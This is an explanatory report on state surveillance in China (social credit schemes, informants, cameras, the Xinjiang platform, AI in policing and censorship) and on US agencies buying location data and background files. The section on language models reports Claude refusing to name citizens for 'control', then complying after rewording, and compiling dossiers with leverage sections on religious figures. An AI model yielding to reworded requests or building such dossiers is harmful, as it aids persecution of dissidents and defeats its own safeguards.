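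When COVID-19 arrived, Meritown quickly added rules, including the mask penalty and the disease control bonus in Sun's example. That bonus equalled 500 hours of volunteering at the usual rate of 2 points for ten hours. The city had earlier added rewards for volunteers to promote civic engagement. Changing a law takes much longer than changing the scheme's rules, which helps explain why local leaders liked the scheme.

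Knight counts at least 15 provinces and 19 municipalities that changed their social credit rules, whether or not they scored residents. Some changes were lenient. Jiangsu's planners suggested suspending blacklists for businesses that the pandemic had pushed into breaking contracts or missing tax payments, and the city of Yancheng promised to process credit repair applications within a day.

Hangzhou proposed rating residents' health from 0 to 100, deducting 1.5 points for drinking 200 millilitres of alcohol and 3 for smoking five cigarettes, and adding 1 for sleeping seven and a half hours. The public objected so strongly that the authorities backed down four days after announcing the plan, The Wire China reports. The pandemic made millions of people notice a system that had barely affected them before, which helped the legal scholars who wanted limits on it.

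### Rongcheng after the limits

Rongcheng ran China's best-known point scheme. By 2019 it scored 738,000 residents on 391 indicators, deducting 5 points for jaywalking, 10 for an extravagant wedding and 50 for spreading negative information on the messaging app WeChat. Like Meritown, it started people at 1,000 points and graded them from AAA to D. The two designs are so similar that Rongcheng should not count as independent evidence that Chinese cities generally worked this way. Kostka and other experts told The Wire China that few local governments had managed anything comparable, and Knight said Chinese policymakers and lawyers were "horrified" by Rongcheng's scheme because much of what it punished was legal.

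After Beijing set limits on such schemes in 2019 and 2020, Rongcheng made its scheme voluntary, removed the penalties for low scores and greatly reduced the types of behaviour covered. German journalists who visited in 2024 found that nobody cared about collecting points any more, according to The China Story. Even when the scheme was stricter, few people on the streets of central Rongcheng had heard of it. It mattered more in the villages, where committees gave high scorers extra rice, cooking oil and cash.

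### Suzhou and the voluntary apps

Suzhou, a rich city near Shanghai, built a milder scheme called "Osmanthus Points", which began in 2016 and covered 13 million people. The city scores residents out of 200, using basic personal information, social security payments and entries on official blacklists and reward lists. At first the score also counted hours volunteered and blood donated, which proved controversial. Residents can see their score by scanning their identity cards at a terminal. A good score lets them borrow library books without a deposit, travel more cheaply on public transport and get discounts at tourist sites. There was talk of showing passengers' scores to drivers on the ride-hailing service DiDi, but Knight found no sign that this happened.

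Most of the surviving schemes look more like Suzhou's than Meritown's. Hangzhou's has over five million registered users, and its perks include cheaper parking and hospital treatment before payment. Participation in city schemes can be optional in practice, although Chen and Grossklags classify it as compulsory because the rules cover all adults who live and work in a city. Researchers from Digital Asia Hub, an internet research group, tried the apps for Xiamen's and Fuzhou's schemes and visited places that accept the scores. They found that residents have to sign up before they get a score.

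These schemes can still deduct points. Changde, in Hunan province, takes off 30 for smoking where it is banned and adds 20 for a charitable donation. But stated penalties for a low total have mostly gone. The secrecy is harder to assess. Hangzhou doesn't disclose how it calculates its score, and none of the four schemes that Chen and Grossklags examined closely published the weights of its main categories. A resident who misses out on a discount may be unable to find out why.

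Most people gained little and lost even less. In a later village pilot in Suining, officials labelled 565 people trustworthy and 38 untrustworthy. The trustworthy villagers got access to cheaper loans, free health checks and discounted haircuts. Knight could not establish whether anything happened to the 38 labelled untrustworthy. Petitioners in Meritown and officials hoping for promotion had much more to lose, which an average across all residents does not show.

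The number of schemes still running is uncertain. Chen and Grossklags found 56 in early 2024, the best recent figure, but they worked from public documents, websites and apps, which can remain available after a scheme falls out of use. The China Story describes most local experiments as cancelled or quietly abandoned. Both accounts can be true if dozens of cities still offer a score but few residents look at it. Compulsory scoring with penalties seems to have nearly disappeared.

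The idea of scoring residents has survived. Ten cities agreed in 2022 to work towards recognising one another's scores, so that high scorers could claim perks in the other cities, and the central government's action plan for 2024 and 2025 included more work on points as incentives. If many cities joined, residents could end up with something close to a national score without Beijing creating one, though cities would first have to reconcile their different scales and rules. So far the central government has put more effort into its planned company ratings. The *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status* (2026) calls for grades from A to D, updated at least once a year, and tells ministries to remove unauthorised local company ratings by the end of 2026, but it contains no equivalent for residents.

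## Political policing in China

Chinese officials deal with dissent mainly through the police, the Communist Party's security committees and millions of informants, and they have little need for social credit. Some cities' social credit schemes did take points from petitioners, and a court order can keep a debtor off a plane. But an officer trying to find out which workers are planning a strike would learn almost nothing from a list of unpaid court judgments. Minxin Pei's book *The Sentinel State* (2024) is the fullest account of how officers get such information.

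### How the party divides the work

Pei believes that the party learned the value of prevention from the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989. He told Cheung (2024) in *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State* that killing protesters exposed the party's weakness and wrecked its reputation. Calling in troops is also risky because they may not obey. Over the next three decades, the party got better at working out who might challenge it and stopping them early.

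At the start of each year, the central Political-Legal Committee, the party body that oversees domestic security, holds a conference to set priorities. Political-legal committees at every lower level of government then meet to pass the orders down. They coordinate the police with many organisations that aren't security agencies, such as universities, state-owned companies and neighbourhood committees. Pei calls this "distributed surveillance", and told China Leadership Monitor that no communist regime in the Soviet bloc had a comparable party bureaucracy.

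China's secret police can be small because they have so much help. Pei told Kuo that roughly 100,000 agents probably work for the Ministry of Public Security's First Bureau, which handles domestic security. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had 91,000 full-time officers for a far smaller population, and the same ratio in China would mean about 8.4 million officers. Distributing surveillance also hides much of its cost, because universities and companies pay their own security staff.

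Mei (2026), in *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, a study from the American research organisation RAND, sees less coordination than Pei does. Mei argues that Xi Jinping has centralised political authority over domestic security without unifying the fragmented bureaucracy that does the work. The two views are compatible because Pei is comparing China with other dictatorships, and a system can be better organised than the Stasi's and still frustrate its leaders.

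### Informants and watch lists

The most common informants are the *xinxiyuan*, or "information personnel", who are mostly unpaid and seem to report to local party cells. Pei roughly estimates that they make up 0.7% to 1.1% of the population, or 9.8 to 15.4 million people. Only about 3% of what they pass on is "enemy intelligence", such as news about dissidents or followers of Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement. The rest is about society in general, which lets officials spot trouble before a leader emerges.

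The police also recruit their own informants, whose total number is secret. According to a police gazetteer Pei found from Shaanxi province, about 10% infiltrate criminal gangs, dissident groups and underground churches, and about 40% watch particular places, such as libraries, railway stations and shopping malls, which the police call "battlefields". The other half tell their handlers what they have been hearing. The party can recruit these people because it controls so many jobs and opportunities, and because refusing it is risky.

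The authorities most closely watch people on two lists. The Ministry of Public Security runs one, called Key Populations, and the political-legal committees probably run the other, Key Individuals, which includes repeat petitioners, members of banned religious groups, former soldiers and people from ethnic minorities. Pei estimates that the two lists together cover 7.3 to 12.7 million people. If the 100,000 domestic security agents had to watch all of them, each would be responsible for 73 to 127 people, so local officials and informants do most of the checking. Around politically sensitive dates, such as the national legislature's annual session, the authorities may assign five people to a single target.

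Pei based these estimates on local yearbooks. Most of China's nearly 3,000 county-level jurisdictions publish one, which briefly describes the year's achievements, including those of the police. Some yearbooks gave the number of informants recruited or people being watched, and Pei extrapolated from these figures to the whole country. The counties that disclosed figures may not be typical, and officials writing about their own achievements have a reason to count informants who never report anything. The estimates are good enough to establish that the network has millions of members, but not whether it has nine million or fifteen million.

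### Cameras, phones and grid attendants

China has two big camera programmes. The Ministry of Public Security operates Skynet, which covers only urban areas and which only the police can use. Local political-legal committees are responsible for Sharp Eyes, which began in 2016 and covers much of the countryside as well. The police also have full access to Sharp Eyes. Local governments, businesses and residential communities built and paid for many parts of it, so its equipment may be less advanced and less secure than Skynet's.

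Nobody outside the government knows how many cameras there are. A magazine of the party newspaper People's Daily boasted of 20 million in 2017, while one later estimate gives Skynet alone 600 million (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025, *The party's AI*). The Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, funded the study, which comes from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank set up to advise the Australian government.

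During the 2010s, police forces across China bought equipment that combined face recognition with phone trackers and biometric databases. NetAskari's *Smart Policing With Chinese Characters* describes a 2018 Tsinghua University handbook on how the police could use data collected in bulk. When these tools work together, they can be very fast. In 2020, a police newspaper reported that the system in Hangzhou had matched a man on the street to a known fugitive and that officers had arrested him within 17 minutes. Phone tracking may matter more than face recognition. Pei says that if someone travels from Beijing to Shanghai, the Shanghai police can locate them as soon as they turn on their phone.

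Under grid management, officials divide a neighbourhood into grids of roughly 1,000 people, or 300 households, and assign each grid an attendant with a smartphone app. The attendant patrols and reports anything from rubbish and traffic problems to signs of unrest, and higher offices either deal with the report or pass it up. Covering the whole country this way would require about 1.4 million attendants. The city of Beijing tried the system about two decades ago, and the government began extending it nationwide about a decade later. Paying the attendants and combining their reports have both proved difficult, but Pei still thinks grid management is more likely to succeed than social credit, which is technically harder.

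The protests against COVID lockdowns in late 2022 tested all of this. They took the authorities by surprise. Pei notes that they broke out on a Saturday, when many officials were off duty, and that Shanghai had to wait for instructions from Beijing. Afterwards, the police traced even protesters who had covered their faces, visited them at home and warned them not to do it again. Pei says that a mask or hat can defeat a face recognition camera, which is probably true of the camera, but a masked protester who carries a phone is still easy to find. The system was much better at identifying protesters than at foreseeing a protest by people who weren't on any list. (A later section covers the statistical studies of how surveillance affects unrest.)

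### The Xinjiang platform

In Xinjiang, the north-western region where most Uyghurs live, the authorities also tried to automate the choice of suspects. Police used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combined records about residents and flagged people for investigation. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the phone app that connected officers to the platform and reverse-engineered it with the help of Cure53, a Berlin security firm. It published the findings in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019).

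The platform tracked the movements of phones, identity cards and vehicles, and collected records of electricity use and visits to petrol stations. Officers entered much of the other data by hand at checkpoints and on home visits, including people's height, blood type, religious practice and political affiliation.

Most of the behaviour the platform flagged was ordinary and legal. It picked out people who used a phone registered to somebody else, used more electricity than normal or left their home area without police permission. Other signs of suspicion in the app included rarely socialising with neighbours, often avoiding the front door, and using any of 51 network tools, among them WhatsApp and many virtual private networks. Many of the rules did not require advanced AI. Human Rights Watch found that they were simple conditions, such as one under which police should investigate the driver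 of a car if it was registered to someone else.

Each alert required an officer to question the person, sometimes search their phone, and record whether the suspicion remained. An officer investigating high electricity use might learn that the household had bought new appliances and enter that as the explanation.

The authorities sent other people to detention camps. According to a secret bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious during one week in June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" and put another 706 in criminal detention, together about two-thirds of those flagged. Early versions of the platform misidentified some people or wrongly classed them as high risk, as Ryan and colleagues note, but the police had orders to follow it without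 question, so people were detained by mistake.

Much less is known about the platform today. In the March 2026 CIVICUS interview *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting*, Ryan describes it in the present tense as producing risk scores from cameras, phone scanners and informants, but gives no source. Procurement records offer some indirect evidence. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) reports on a review by the Center for Advanced Defense Studies, a Washington research group, of some 346,000 government procurement records from Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. The Xinjiang records run to April 2025. The collection includes references to "11 types and 59 kinds of key persons" and an alarm for identifying "non-Han persons". The authorities have therefore probably not given up ethnic surveillance, but they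 may have replaced or renamed the platform.

### Red health codes in Zhengzhou

The clearest Chinese case of officials using an automated restriction to prevent a protest involved the pandemic health code, not social credit or a police database. People had to show the code, a coloured symbol on their phones, to use public transport and enter buildings. A green code let them in, while a red one kept them out and could mean quarantine.

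In April 2022, several small banks in Henan province froze withdrawals. Depositors from all over China began travelling to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their money. In June, many of them scanned a code on arrival and their health codes turned red, although they had no known contact with the virus. Some who had stayed at home got red codes too, after scanning a picture of a Zhengzhou code.

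Zhengzhou's discipline inspection commission published its findings on 22 June. Officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors, of whom 446 had scanned a code on entering the city and 871 had scanned one from elsewhere. The commission punished five officials. The most senior was Feng Xianbin, a deputy head of the city's political-legal committee, who lost both party and government posts. The others received lesser penalties, ranging from demerits to a demotion.

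Linking and acting usually take a lot of police work, but here they took very little. The officials had the depositors' names and a system that already controlled everyone's movements, so they could block 1,317 people without sending officers to their homes. This was also an obvious abuse of a public health measure that everybody used, and people across China were furious about it. A quieter measure against petitioners alone might not have led to anyone losing their job.

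The red codes delayed the depositors, but on 10 July a large crowd gathered outside the central bank's Zhengzhou branch, where men in plain clothes attacked the protesters and dragged them away. The authorities then announced that they would start repaying customers, smallest deposits first. China ended most health code checks that December, so officials would now need a different system to obstruct protesters in the same way.

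### Language models in security offices

The best evidence that Chinese security officials use large language models comes from Anthropic, an American company whose model, Claude, they were using against the company's rules. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers accounts it shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic could see what these users asked Claude to do, which is much better evidence than a tender or a brochure. However, outsiders still have to trust its judgement of who the users were, and it chose these cases because they were unusual.

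One account seems to have belonged to a city's cyber police. Its operators used Claude to follow public sentiment online, query a government surveillance database and write daily reports on politically sensitive incidents. A local state security bureau used Claude for daily briefings on dissidents abroad and wrote a manual so that colleagues could do the same. The bureau also asked Claude for the meeting point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver.

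The most direct case of target selection involved a police academy student who got Claude to name ten private citizens for "control", which could mean intercepting a petitioner, summoning someone for a coercive talk or watching their movements and messages. Claude refused at first but complied after the student reworded the request. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) attributes this kind of target selection to the Chinese government. The student's work is weaker evidence of government involvement than that attribution implies, and Anthropic does not report whether anybody acted on the ten names.

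Another operator ran what looks like an intelligence desk for religious affairs. The operator used Claude to compile dossiers on Catholic cardinals in Asia, Presbyterian leaders in Taiwan, Tibetan exiles and Falun Gong members, each with a section for anything that could serve as leverage. Axios reports that an office that once needed "many teams of analysts" now produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. If the investigations are sound, the assistant saves a great deal of labor, but nobody outside the office can judge their quality.

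AI did not always save so much labor. A third operation, probably run by a government contractor, scored foreign news articles for political sensitivity and rewrote them in official language. It handled about 15 to 30 articles a day, few enough for one person to read. AI's language skills may matter more than the volume of text it can process. In a campaign against Uyghurs in Syria, an operator who did not speak Arabic used Claude to write recruitment messages in the local dialect and translate the replies as they came in.

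Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that AI is making surveillance cheaper and more efficient without really changing whom governments target. Klein has also seen banned users switch to open models, which anyone can run without the developer's permission. OpenAI had earlier found someone linked to Chinese law enforcement using ChatGPT to edit reports on operations against dissidents, according to Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026).

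American companies can observe only the officials who use American models. Many Chinese police bureaus announced in 2025 that they had adopted DeepSeek, a Chinese model, for jobs such as assessing risks, dispatching officers and analysing data. One county in Gansu province said its system could analyse suspects' movements and vehicle features. These announcements make it likely that domestic use is much wider than the cases Anthropic found, but they reveal little about how well the systems work.

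### Automated censorship and the people behind it

Chinese law requires internet companies to censor their users, and this has created a market for software that does it cheaply. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance built systems for their own platforms and now sell them to smaller firms. Baidu's product checks text, images and video, blocks what is clearly forbidden and sends doubtful items to human reviewers. Tencent's product assigns users risk scores based on their behaviour, and can also check group chats and announcements on workplace platforms.

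The companies still need people to review content. Ryan and colleagues examined more than 100 advertisements for these jobs from 2025 (one chapter says exactly 100). Employers wanted "political acumen" and a sense of which stories might become sensitive. Software could find a banned word in seconds, but it struggled with satire, coded language and the party's shifting limits on what people may say. Most of the jobs paid 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month, or about 420 to 840 US dollars.

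Job advertisements are good evidence that companies were still hiring reviewers, but they don't show what share of the decisions people made. Reviewers also had to report the software's mistakes and help improve it, which would reduce the need for reviewers. ASPI's team expects that need to shrink. The advertisements are from 2025, so they are a poor guide to what the newest models can do.

Chinese chatbots can also censor, either by refusing to answer or by misdescribing things. A national standard requires developers to test their models with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, many of them political. When ASPI's researchers showed an Alibaba model a photograph of a protest against abuses in Xinjiang, it described the protesters' signs as carrying "incorrect statements". A misdescription like this may be harder to notice than a deleted post.

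### Monitoring in minority languages

Most Chinese language models are poor at Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. China has about 12 million Uyghurs and 6 million Tibetans, too few to make an advanced model profitable, so the state is funding development. In 2023 the Ministry of Education set up a national laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing to build models in all four languages. The laboratory openly says it wants to use them to analyse public opinion, and it plans a "prevention and control platform" that would follow online topics, assess sentiment and issue warnings.

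Automated censorship in Tibetan and Uyghur is at an earlier stage than in Chinese. Ryan and colleagues found systems in development and some tests, but no national platform in operation. In September 2025, China Mobile's Tibet branch sought a contractor to move a Tibetan language model onto Huawei servers, so at least one such model existed by then. Companies were still advertising for reviewers who could read Tibetan and Uyghur.

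China's law on ethnic unity, which took effect in mid-2026, could increase the demand for political policing. It requires schools to teach in Mandarin and forbids parents to pass on ideas that harm ethnic unity. Lopez and Ottinger (2026), in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, argue that only AI could supply enough labour to enforce rules that broad. That may be right for online speech, but to learn what parents tell their children at home, the authorities would still need informants or microphones in people's homes.

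### Courts, prisons and systems still on paper

The best-documented AI in Chinese criminal justice is Shanghai's 206 System, which the technology company iFlyTek built and the city launched in 2019. It gathers evidence from police, prosecutors and courts, checks whether a suspect meets the conditions for arrest, and estimates how dangerous the person is. Two academics with inside access confirmed that its recommendations on arrest, detention and bail drew on more than 50 variables, including a suspect's occupation, assets and credit history (which may mean loan records rather than social credit). Prosecutors told defendants the system's recommendations but did not fully disclose its data, model or accuracy.

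China's top court says AI will only assist and never make rulings. But prosecutors in Shanghai have a newer system based on language models, and a prosecutor who prefers probation when the system recommends prison must explain why and fill in an approval form. A busy prosecutor may well find it easier to agree. The software can hardly raise the conviction rate, since Chinese courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024 and convicted 99.7% of defendants. It could have more effect on who is detained before trial and how long people spend in prison.

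The evidence for most other systems is thinner. Ryan and colleagues warn that officials and vendors both gain by exaggerating, and that some of the abilities they describe may be marketing or propaganda. Patents are even weaker evidence, because an inventor can patent a system that nobody builds. The last two entries in this table come from China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026), which reviewed such patents.

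| System | Intended use | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anhui case-handling system | Helps prosecutors with theft, injury and driving cases, and reportedly cuts review time by 50% to 70% | Launched in April 2025 |
| Shenzhen trial system | Drafts judgments in civil and commercial cases after a judge confirms the key facts | The court's own description, 2024 |
| Panyu Prison roll call | Flags prisoners whose faces seem angry, so that a psychologist can step in | Reports of a rollout |
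| Tipsoft prison software | Scores inmates for danger and "viciousness" | Vendor's advertising |
| Zhangjiang Town platform, Shanghai | Raises an alarm when a crowd gathers | Requirement in a 2023 procurement document |
| Fujian Police Academy crowd detector | Warns police of a possible protest, using cameras, sound sensors and official reports | Patent document, December 2025 |
| Chongqing petitioner monitor | Rates petitioners' risk and alerts police to signs of strong emotion | Patent |

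There is some evidence that predictive policing is being put into practice. According to OODA Loop's *China Overhauls World’s Biggest Surveillance Network With Advanced AI*, the Financial Times examined more than a dozen procurement documents, interviewed people who knew about the contracts, and found that local governments were installing new AI cameras and software as Beijing pushed the police to predict trouble. This shows that governments are buying and installing such systems, but not that the predictions are accurate. Wang (2025), in *China’s Security State Sells an A.I. Dream*, reported from a Beijing conference where companies were advertising AI to the police, though sales pitches are weaker evidence than the procurement documents and interviews.

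Mei describes the effort as a workaround. The party wants AI platforms to show the centre more of what local offices are doing, which is easier than reorganising them. But many of the proposed systems would rely on reports that grid attendants type into their phones, and a bored or dishonest attendant could enter false information as easily as they could give it to a human superior.

The system described in the Chongqing patent would class petitioners as high risk if they had posted inflammatory comments more than three times in a month, had gone a year without steady work, were homeless, or had not left the house for a week. Some people will have become petitioners because they lost their homes or jobs and couldn't get officials to listen, and they could easily meet several of these conditions.

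## How US agencies buy personal data

US agencies mainly buy two kinds of personal data. The first is phone location histories, which come largely from the advertising industry. The second is background files, in which companies compile a person's addresses, relatives, vehicles and court cases from public records and other businesses. Officials call all of this "commercially available information" because in theory anyone can buy it. Companies that collect or buy such data and sell access to it are called data brokers.

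### From an app to a government screen

Suppose Maria, a nurse in Phoenix, installs a free weather app and lets it use her location. Her phone has an advertising identifier, a string of characters that doesn't include her name but lets advertisers recognise her device across apps.

When Maria opens the app, it auctions the space for an advertisement. In the fraction of a second before the advertisement appears, an exchange sends many possible buyers data that can include her identifier, her phone model, the app's name and her coordinates. Only one company wins, but the losing bidders have received her coordinates too. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accused the broker Mobilewalla of keeping data from auctions it had not won.

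Maria's location can also leak through code inside the app. Some location companies pay developers to include code that sends coordinates straight to the company. In 2020 the news site Motherboard found that Muslim Pro, a popular prayer app, contained code from X-Mode, a company that sold location data to US military contractors.

A broker then combines records from thousands of apps. Each record may contain only an identifier, a time, a latitude and a longitude. According to an FTC complaint, the broker Gravy Analytics claimed to process more than 17 billion signals a day from about a billion devices. Its subsidiary Venntel sold the data to government agencies.

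Agencies usually buy access to search products instead of raw records. Two of the best known are Penlink's Webloc and Babel Street's Locate X. An analyst draws a shape on a map around a clinic or a street corner, chooses some dates, and gets a list of the phones that were there. The analyst can then select a phone to see where else it has been and follow it back to the house where it spends most nights.

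The data is incomplete and sometimes inaccurate. A phone may appear only when its owner uses certain apps, and some coordinates are estimated from an internet address and could be miles off. Since 2021, iPhone apps have also had to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps. A search can therefore miss somebody who was at the clinic, or place somebody there who was only nearby.

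### Why removing the names does not help

Brokers often describe this data as anonymous. In *Unique in the Crowd*, de Montjoye and colleagues (2013) tested how much protection anonymity gives, using fifteen months of phone records for 1.5 million people in a European country. The records gave each person's position only to the nearest phone mast and the nearest hour. The researchers picked random points from a person's record and checked how many other people in the dataset matched all of them. Four points were enough to single out about 95% of people.

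So few points are needed because each one rules out most of the remaining candidates. If five million people were spread evenly over 1,000 mast areas and moved at random, knowing where someone was at one hour would leave 5,000 candidates, a second hour would leave about five, and a third would almost always leave one. Real people crowd into the same city centres and keep similar hours, so telling them apart takes a little more information.

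To link a unique location trail to a name, an analyst needs outside knowledge, such as who lives at the address where the phone spends the night. A phone that is at Maria's house overnight and at her hospital during her shifts is unlikely to belong to anyone but Maria. In 2021 The Pillar, a Catholic news outlet, used commercial app data to link a phone running the gay dating app Grindr to a senior official of the US bishops' conference, who resigned. A federal agency with access to address records can do this far more easily than a small newsroom.

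### Who buys what

Most public information about these purchases comes from contract records that reporters and campaigners have found. The table lists some of the better-documented contracts. ICE is Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which arrests and deports people inside the country, and CBP is Customs and Border Protection.

| Agency | Purchase | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Secret Service | Babel Street tools, including Locate X, 2017–18 | $2 million |
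| ICE | Venntel location data, 2018 | $190,000 |
| CBP | Three kinds of software, including Venntel, 2019 | $1.1 million |
| CBP | Venntel location data, 2020 | $476,000 |
| Special Operations Command | Extra Locate X licences, 2020 | $90,000 |
| ICE | LexisNexis background files, 2021 | Up to $22.1 million |
| ICE | Penlink tools, including Webloc, 2025 | A little over $2 million |

These are small sums for a federal agency. They also understate what the government spends, since agencies can buy data through contractors or as part of a larger software contract.

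A 2023 review by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that ICE, CBP and the Secret Service had all broken privacy rules when buying location data, partly by failing to complete the required privacy assessments first. It also found that one CBP employee had used the data to track co-workers. ICE later said it had stopped using such data, but started buying it again with its purchase of Webloc.

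The Defense Department buys personal data for intelligence as well as military operations. In a January 2021 memo to Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat who has investigated these purchases for years, the Defense Intelligence Agency said it bought phone location data from the United States and abroad. It kept the American records in a separate database, which staff had been allowed to search five times in two and a half years. The National Security Agency (NSA) has bought records of Americans' internet traffic, though its policy was not to buy location data from phones known to be in the United States. That policy may not last. In *Wyden Calls on Senate to Reform Mass Surveillance* (2026), the senator complained that Joshua Rudd, the nominee to lead the NSA, would not commit to it.

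Even a database of billions of location points is little use for finding someone whose phone isn't in it. Criminal investigators at the IRS, the US tax authority, subscribed to Venntel's location data in 2017 and 2018 but failed to locate any of the suspects they were looking for.

### The background files

LexisNexis (Accurint) and Thomson Reuters (CLEAR), both better known for legal research, sell the most widely used background files. A search for someone might return their current and past addresses, phone numbers, likely relatives, car registration, licences and any lawsuits. Some of this comes from courthouses and property registers. Other details come from companies, including the "header" of a credit report, which lists a person's name, address, date of birth and Social Security number but not their debts.

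These files may matter more to ordinary enforcement than phone tracking, because an officer who wants to arrest someone usually needs a name and address. ICE staff searched the LexisNexis database more than 1.2 million times in seven months of 2021, according to records that the Intercept published in 2022. Location data can't easily supply a name, while background files contain little else, so each makes the other more valuable. (The next section covers the software that joins them.)

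Thomson Reuters also gave ICE access to utility records. *American Dragnet* (2022), a report from Georgetown University's law school, calculated that ICE could use such records to find the new address of three in four American adults after they moved and connected the gas, electricity, phone or internet. People can't easily stay out of these records, because it's very hard to live in a house without electricity. After pressure from Wyden, the industry body that supplied the records said in 2021 that it had stopped selling them for this purpose.

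### The FBI director's testimony

At a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing on 18 March 2026, Wyden asked FBI Director Kash Patel, "Can you commit this morning to not buying Americans' location data?" Patel replied that the bureau "uses all tools" and added, "We do purchase commercially available information that's consistent with the Constitution". He said the purchases complied with the Electronic Communications Privacy Act and had produced valuable intelligence. MediaPost reported the exchange in *Sen. Wyden Calls For Law Prohibiting Feds From Buying Consumer Data*.

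Many accounts treated this as an admission that the FBI buys location data. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Patel had reversed what the previous director, Christopher Wray, told Congress in 2023. Wray had said the FBI was not then buying location data from internet advertising, as far as he knew, though it had once done so for a pilot project. A senator went further in the Congressional Record (2026) and said Patel had confirmed purchases of Americans' location data.

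Patel did not quite confirm that the FBI buys location data, because "commercially available information" could mean LexisNexis files, which the FBI was already known to use. But he passed up an easy chance to rule out location data, and Wyden took his answer as a yes. Wyden is probably right, although Patel's answer doesn't show which company the FBI pays, how much data it gets or how often agents search it.

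Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, defended the purchases. Uren (2026) argued in *FBI Says Why Get a Warrant When You Have Kash* that the risk of abuse, once theoretical, now felt more immediate.

### Carpenter and Chatrie

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, so courts first decide whether an agency has conducted a search. For decades, they usually ruled that police who got information from a company had not conducted one. The Supreme Court developed this "third-party doctrine" in 1970s cases about bank and telephone records, reasoning that people who voluntarily give information to a business take the risk that the business will pass it on.

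*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) made an exception. Police investigating a string of robberies had ordered a phone company to produce a suspect's location records without a warrant. The court ruled that this was a search. It reasoned that phone locations reveal far more than a list of dialled numbers, and that people don't really choose to share their movements by carrying a phone, since nearly everyone must carry one. The ruling covered seven days or more of records and did not decide whether obtaining records for a shorter period is also a search.

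The Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). In 2019 a man robbed a Virginia credit union of $195,000. The police had no suspect, so they got a warrant requiring Google to identify phones that had been within 150 metres of the credit union. Google first produced records for 19 unnamed users, then more detailed movements for nine of them, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson noted in a concurring opinion that the officers had first asked for further data on all 19 and cut the list only because Google insisted.

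Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, held that obtaining even two hours of this data was a search. Google's records were much more precise than those in *Carpenter*. They placed a phone within about 20 metres, rather than within an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles, and typically recorded its position 720 times a day instead of 101. The government had argued that Chatrie chose to turn on Google's location service. Kagan replied that almost everything people do on a smartphone requires some such choice, and that they do not give up their privacy by using their phones in ordinary ways. The court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

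A Webloc search works much like the first two stages of the Google search, but without a judge to approve it or a company to insist on a shorter list. Brokers may also have become more useful to the police because Google says it can no longer answer these warrants. It received more than 11,000 of them in 2020, but in July 2025 it moved the location records onto users' own phones.

### Is buying data a search?

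In neither case did the police buy the data. They ordered a company to hand over records in *Carpenter* and used a warrant to compel Google to do so in *Chatrie*. Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* points out that courts have not directly decided whether buying the same kind of data counts as a search. This gap, known as the data-broker loophole, lets an agency buy data that it would otherwise need a warrant or court order to obtain.

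The wording of *Chatrie* supports arguments both for and against requiring a warrant when agencies buy phone location data. Kagan wrote that the police intrude on a person's privacy "when they demand the information", and an agency's lawyer can argue that a buyer demands nothing. Elsewhere the opinion describes the search as happening when police "access" or "acquire" the data, which a buyer also does. In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito complained that the police would now need a warrant whenever they get phone location data from a third party. That reading would cover purchases, but dissents don't bind lower courts, and dissenting judges often describe a ruling as broadly as they can to criticise it.

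Tokson (2024), in *Government Purchases of Private Data*, found that most government bodies that had considered the question thought buying data was a valid way around the Fourth Amendment, though some disagreed. Their main argument is that a company may sell its own records, just as a witness may choose to talk to the police. They also argue that data on open sale can't be very private and that users gave their apps permission. In a 2021 memo, the Defense Intelligence Agency said it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant to buy commercial data for intelligence. Orin Kerr concluded in *Buying Data and the Fourth Amendment* (2021) that existing law allows such purchases without a warrant.

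Critics reply that Maria loses the same privacy whether the government buys records of her movements or orders a company to hand them over. The Supreme Court has also long held that a hotel clerk can't consent to a police search of a guest's room, because the right to privacy there belongs to the guest. And the claim that "anyone can buy it" is misleading when a broker vets its customers and charges them hundreds of thousands of dollars, since an ordinary person like Maria's neighbour can't buy a subscription to Webloc.

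The dispute depends on whether a broker's records are more like the hotel's own accounts or the contents of the guest's room. One part of *Chatrie* helps the agencies, because Kagan stressed that people used Google's records as a personal journal they could read and edit, whereas hardly anyone has ever seen their own advertising data. But the court protected the phone company's records in *Carpenter*, and customers never saw those either. The critics seem to have the better argument on location data, since both rulings rest on how much a person's movements reveal.

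Justice Neil Gorsuch's approach could be less helpful to them. He agreed that the police had searched Chatrie's data, but because it was Chatrie's property. Chatrie could edit, export and delete the data, and Google called it his information. Maria has no agreement with a broker she has never heard of, so she would find it harder to prove that its record of her movements belonged to her.

Even if the critics won completely on location data, the ruling might not cover background files. Kagan did not overturn the old rulings on bank and telephone records, and Alito pointed out that the police could still obtain someone's purchase history without a warrant. Much of what LexisNexis sells is more like those records than like location data. A court can also rule only if someone brings a case, and most people whose data an agency buys never find out.

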